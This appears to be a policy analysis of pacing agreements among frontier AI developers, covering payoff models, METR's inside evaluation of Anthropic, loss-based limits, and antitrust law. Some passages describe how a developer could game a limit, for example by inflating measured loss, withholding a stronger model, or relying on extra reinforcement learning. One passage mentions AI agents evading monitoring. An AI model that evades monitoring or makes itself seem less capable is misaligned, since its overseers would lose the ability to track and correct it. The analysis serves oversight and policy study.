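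Sacks's test would therefore reveal little about the companies' sincerity. A cautious developer in a stag hunt and an eager one in a prisoner's dilemma would both refuse to stop alone if they expected their rivals to race. A better test would be a step that only an honest company would be willing to take. Letting in outside evaluators could be such a step, because a company planning a secret breach would have more to lose from their presence. This works only if the evaluators can see enough to detect a breach and can report what they find.

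Amodei thinks restraint can also bring rewards. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, the payoff for being the only developer to keep an agreement is higher than it usually is in the models, at least for practices that attract staff or customers. It is less clear that slower development would attract either.

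Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a first step that requires no slowdown and no agreement. A company would publish who has the power to stop a training run, whether anyone has used or tested that power, and how long a system takes to build compared with how long it takes to check. They found that almost all of fifty older control mechanisms, such as referees and second signatures, began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Publishing this information would make later promises more specific and therefore easier to check, though it would not create a penalty for breaking them.

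### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he says is winning the race, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Smaller developers had a similar complaint in August, when the leading companies and the government agreed on the voluntary framework described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

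A self-enforcing agreement has to benefit everyone who keeps it, so a company's gain from an agreement is not in itself an objection to it. However, most of the models assume identical developers. Suppose instead that a slower pace preserves the current order, so that the leader gets 4 per period from the agreement and the follower gets 2, rather than 3 each. If the other payoffs are unchanged, the leader will keep the agreement at any discount factor of 0.25 or more, but the follower will keep it only at 0.75 or more. An agreement that favours the leader is therefore harder to sustain, unless the leader compensates the follower or the terms leave the follower room to catch up.

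Karpf's point about revision is harder to answer, because a promise that its maker can cancel without losing anything won't deter or reassure anyone. He argues that outside monitoring works in banking only because governments require it and can impose large fines. In the repeated-game models, rivals can sometimes impose the penalty themselves, but only if they can see a breach and would respond to it. None of the promises in the table yet provides for both detecting a breach and responding to it.

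### Companies and countries outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies leaves Chinese developers free to race. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. According to Berkowitz, Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

The time this allows depends on how sharply the leaders slow down. Suppose they are six months ahead and outsiders keep advancing at the leaders' old speed. If the leaders slow to half speed, the outsiders catch up in twelve months. If they slow to 80 percent of full speed, the lead lasts thirty months. This supports Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little advantage, although a milder slowdown would also add less time for safety research.

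The calculation may be too pessimistic, because outsiders learn from the leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse methods to steal. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, learning from the leader provides about four fifths of the follower's initial speed. If that were realistic, a slowdown by the leaders would slow the outsiders considerably too, though this effect would shrink as the outsiders caught up.

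China may not stay entirely outside such agreements. ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. By November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack or a breach, though it would not limit how fast either side develops AI.

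## What developers can learn about each other, and what the law allows

Rivals can respond to a broken promise only if they find out about it. In 2026, Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how quickly their base models were improving. Rivals can learn a good deal about a company's progress from these sources, but the sources are much less useful for proving that it has stayed within a limit. In the United States, agreeing on such a limit may also be illegal.

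### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began receiving employee-like access to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

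Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions about the risks. To count as independent, they should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

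METR reports to the public after Anthropic has had the chance to remove confidential details, and no rival receives a fuller version. The arrangement therefore works as a check on Anthropic only if METR is willing to contradict it, which METR has done. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted a missing answer as a negative one.

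### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already started a larger study when Anthropic announced the new access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

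METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on AECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

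Anthropic had not promised any particular speed, so the faster pace broke no agreement. If it had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times its old rate, the main estimate would suggest a breach. But 1.5 is also the bottom of the confidence interval, and some of the other analyses would indicate compliance, so even eleven weeks of inside access would not have settled whether Anthropic had kept its promise. Parties to a speed limit would have to agree in advance on the index, the baseline and the method of calculation, or they would argue about them after every report.

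METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. A chip registry, which would help check limits on computing power, would therefore not have revealed the acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was concerned that the confidential details could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. States face the same difficulty with arms inspections, because the information that reassures a rival may also help it.

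A rival has to trust METR's judgement, but METR depends on companies for access and acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect that access in future. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. In the simplest model of disclosure, others should assume the worst about a party that withholds something it could easily prove. That inference is weak here, because a company with nothing damaging to hide might still want to protect the information from competitors.

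Inside access revealed uncertainty that the public could not see. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

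The public learned this late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came almost four months after July 15. In the numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing could survive a delay of up to six months even at a yearly risk of 11 percent. But if a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, four months now bring as much progress as eight used to.

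### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Publishing measurements regularly could shorten the delay. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would depend partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a base model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the probability a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text has risen from 37 to 47 percent.

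*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers could compare this measure and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although he recognized that they help competitors see more clearly where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

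The trend affects how long developers would have before a limit started to bind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer with a loss of 0.76 would take 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one.

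Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Anthropic answered on December 4, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Rivals learned of the November model within weeks, but of the August model only after about four months.

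This exchange is a small example of conditional cooperation. OpenAI disclosed first, and Anthropic matched it twelve days later. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that Anthropic's loss figures were among the evidence missing from METR's public report, though he had no inside information. If he was right, OpenAI's disclosure persuaded Anthropic to publish figures it had kept out of METR's report a month earlier.

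### Keeping the letter of a loss limit

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them:

1. Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.
2. A developer can move the figure by changing how it trains the model or how it formats the test.
3. A limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

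The first drawback is visible in OpenAI's own models. The table compares their loss with their score on AECI, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

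A developer could therefore respect a loss limit and still race. Suppose two developers respect the limit, and each gets 3 per period if neither compensates with extra reinforcement learning. If only one does, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1.5. If both do, they get 2 each. Extra reinforcement learning is then the dominant strategy. It doesn't break the agreement, so a trigger strategy that responds only to breaches cannot deter it. When both developers use it, they still get more than the 1 each they would get from an open race, but a third less than if neither had used it.

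The second drawback allows a less visible kind of evasion. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want a model to seem slightly worse than it is. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so a company could, for example, leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. Raising the measured loss by 0.03 this way would hide about ten weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

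A common test would help, since outsiders can currently compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. But the test would show only what the submitted model can do, and the developer could have a better one that it didn't submit.

### More measures and more false alarms

Anthropic wants to combine several measures and share data on them with OpenAI and others. According to oaoage, the measures would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evasion matters for oversight because a company loses control of its own research if its AI agents can avoid monitoring.

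Anthropic has already published some figures on AI-led research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's June essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what to do next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. But another copy of Claude judged the answers, and Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor. If a limit depended on the result, a company that designs and grades its own test could adjust the design or the grading, so outsiders would need to run the test or at least audit it.

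Computing power is harder for a company to redefine, but it can be a poor guide to progress. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, although people had often assumed more. Rivals might learn more about a company's intentions from how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check.

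Adding measures closes loopholes but makes false alarms more common. Suppose an agreement uses three independent measures, each of which gives a false alarm in 10 percent of periods. A breach through reinforcement learning affects only one of them, raising its chance of an alarm to 60 percent. If any alarm counts, the chance of at least one is 27 percent when everyone complies and 68 percent after the breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier formula for imperfect evidence implies that each alarm would have to start a race of 17 periods to deter the breach. The developers would then spend 82 percent of their time racing, even though nobody cheated. They should therefore bring in an evaluator after an alarm, and race only if the evaluator finds a breach.

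### Why a joint limit may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, because rivals would be agreeing to halt work on new models and keep them off the market.

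A safety justification might fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company could find out only through years of litigation, while risking triple damages and class actions. A friendly federal government could not fully protect it, because state attorneys general can sue on their own.

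This risk makes an agreement harder to sustain even if nobody sues. In the two-developer example, suppose expected legal costs lower the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 2.5 in each period and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The discount factor needed to deter a breach then rises from 0.5 to 0.63.

The risk also depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, notify the others, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The other developers would pause work on similar models too. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme:

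- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is much greater.

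An evaluator such as METR could serve as the auditor. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If several companies gave it continuous access, it could examine their unredacted evidence and tell the others only whether each was complying. That would keep trade secrets from rivals, but a rule requiring the companies to respond to its findings would raise the legal problem again.

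Felstead observes that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective but also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. Antitrust law is meant to make cartels unstable, so it discourages many of the devices that would help a safety agreement last. For example, the lysine cartel's monthly scorecards helped its members trust each other, but a prosecutor could have used them as evidence.

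Even a promise by a single company can raise an antitrust question. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. That arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output.

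### Information that is safer to share

Sharing information about dangers carries less legal risk than sharing information about the pace of development, because it does not limit what anyone builds or sells. Companies may still be cautious about it. When OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation in 2025, they concentrated on models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that working on unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

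The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets members share information about model copying. An outsider can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another system on them. A company that learns how someone copied a rival's model can defend its own, and the rival reveals little about its unreleased work by passing on the warning. This exchange can last without penalties because a member gains little by staying silent. But it would not help a member find out whether another was training faster than it had promised.

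| Channel | What it reveals | How late | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's access | Internal data and unreleased models, as far as the company allows | During the work | The evaluator |
| An evaluator's public report | Conclusions and whatever evidence the company does not redact | A week after METR's 2026 study ended | Everyone |
| Loss curves | Progress in pretraining | Weeks to four months for Anthropic's latest models | Everyone |
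| Joint tests of public models | Weaknesses in safety | After release | The partner company first |
| Frontier Model Forum | Attempts to copy models | After a company notices an attempt | Participating members |

### Exemptions, reviews and a legal duty

Altman is right that safety work need not wait for an antitrust exemption when a company acts alone, such as by admitting evaluators, publishing its loss or pausing a training run. A joint limit with agreed penalties is a harder case, and most of the proposed legal changes are meant to clarify what companies may do together.

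Felstead suggests that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar exemption for information about dangers from frontier models would protect warnings and incident reports, but it would do little to protect an agreement to slow development.

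Regulators could act without Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They have since opened a joint inquiry into such collaboration, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it advises how antitrust law applies to a specific plan. To request one, they would have to describe their pacing agreement precisely, which none of the public proposals yet does. Neither guidelines nor a review would stop a state from suing.

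A legal duty to stop would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying the law would plainly not be a conspiracy among competitors. When Felstead wrote in June 2026, nothing suggested that such a law was imminent.
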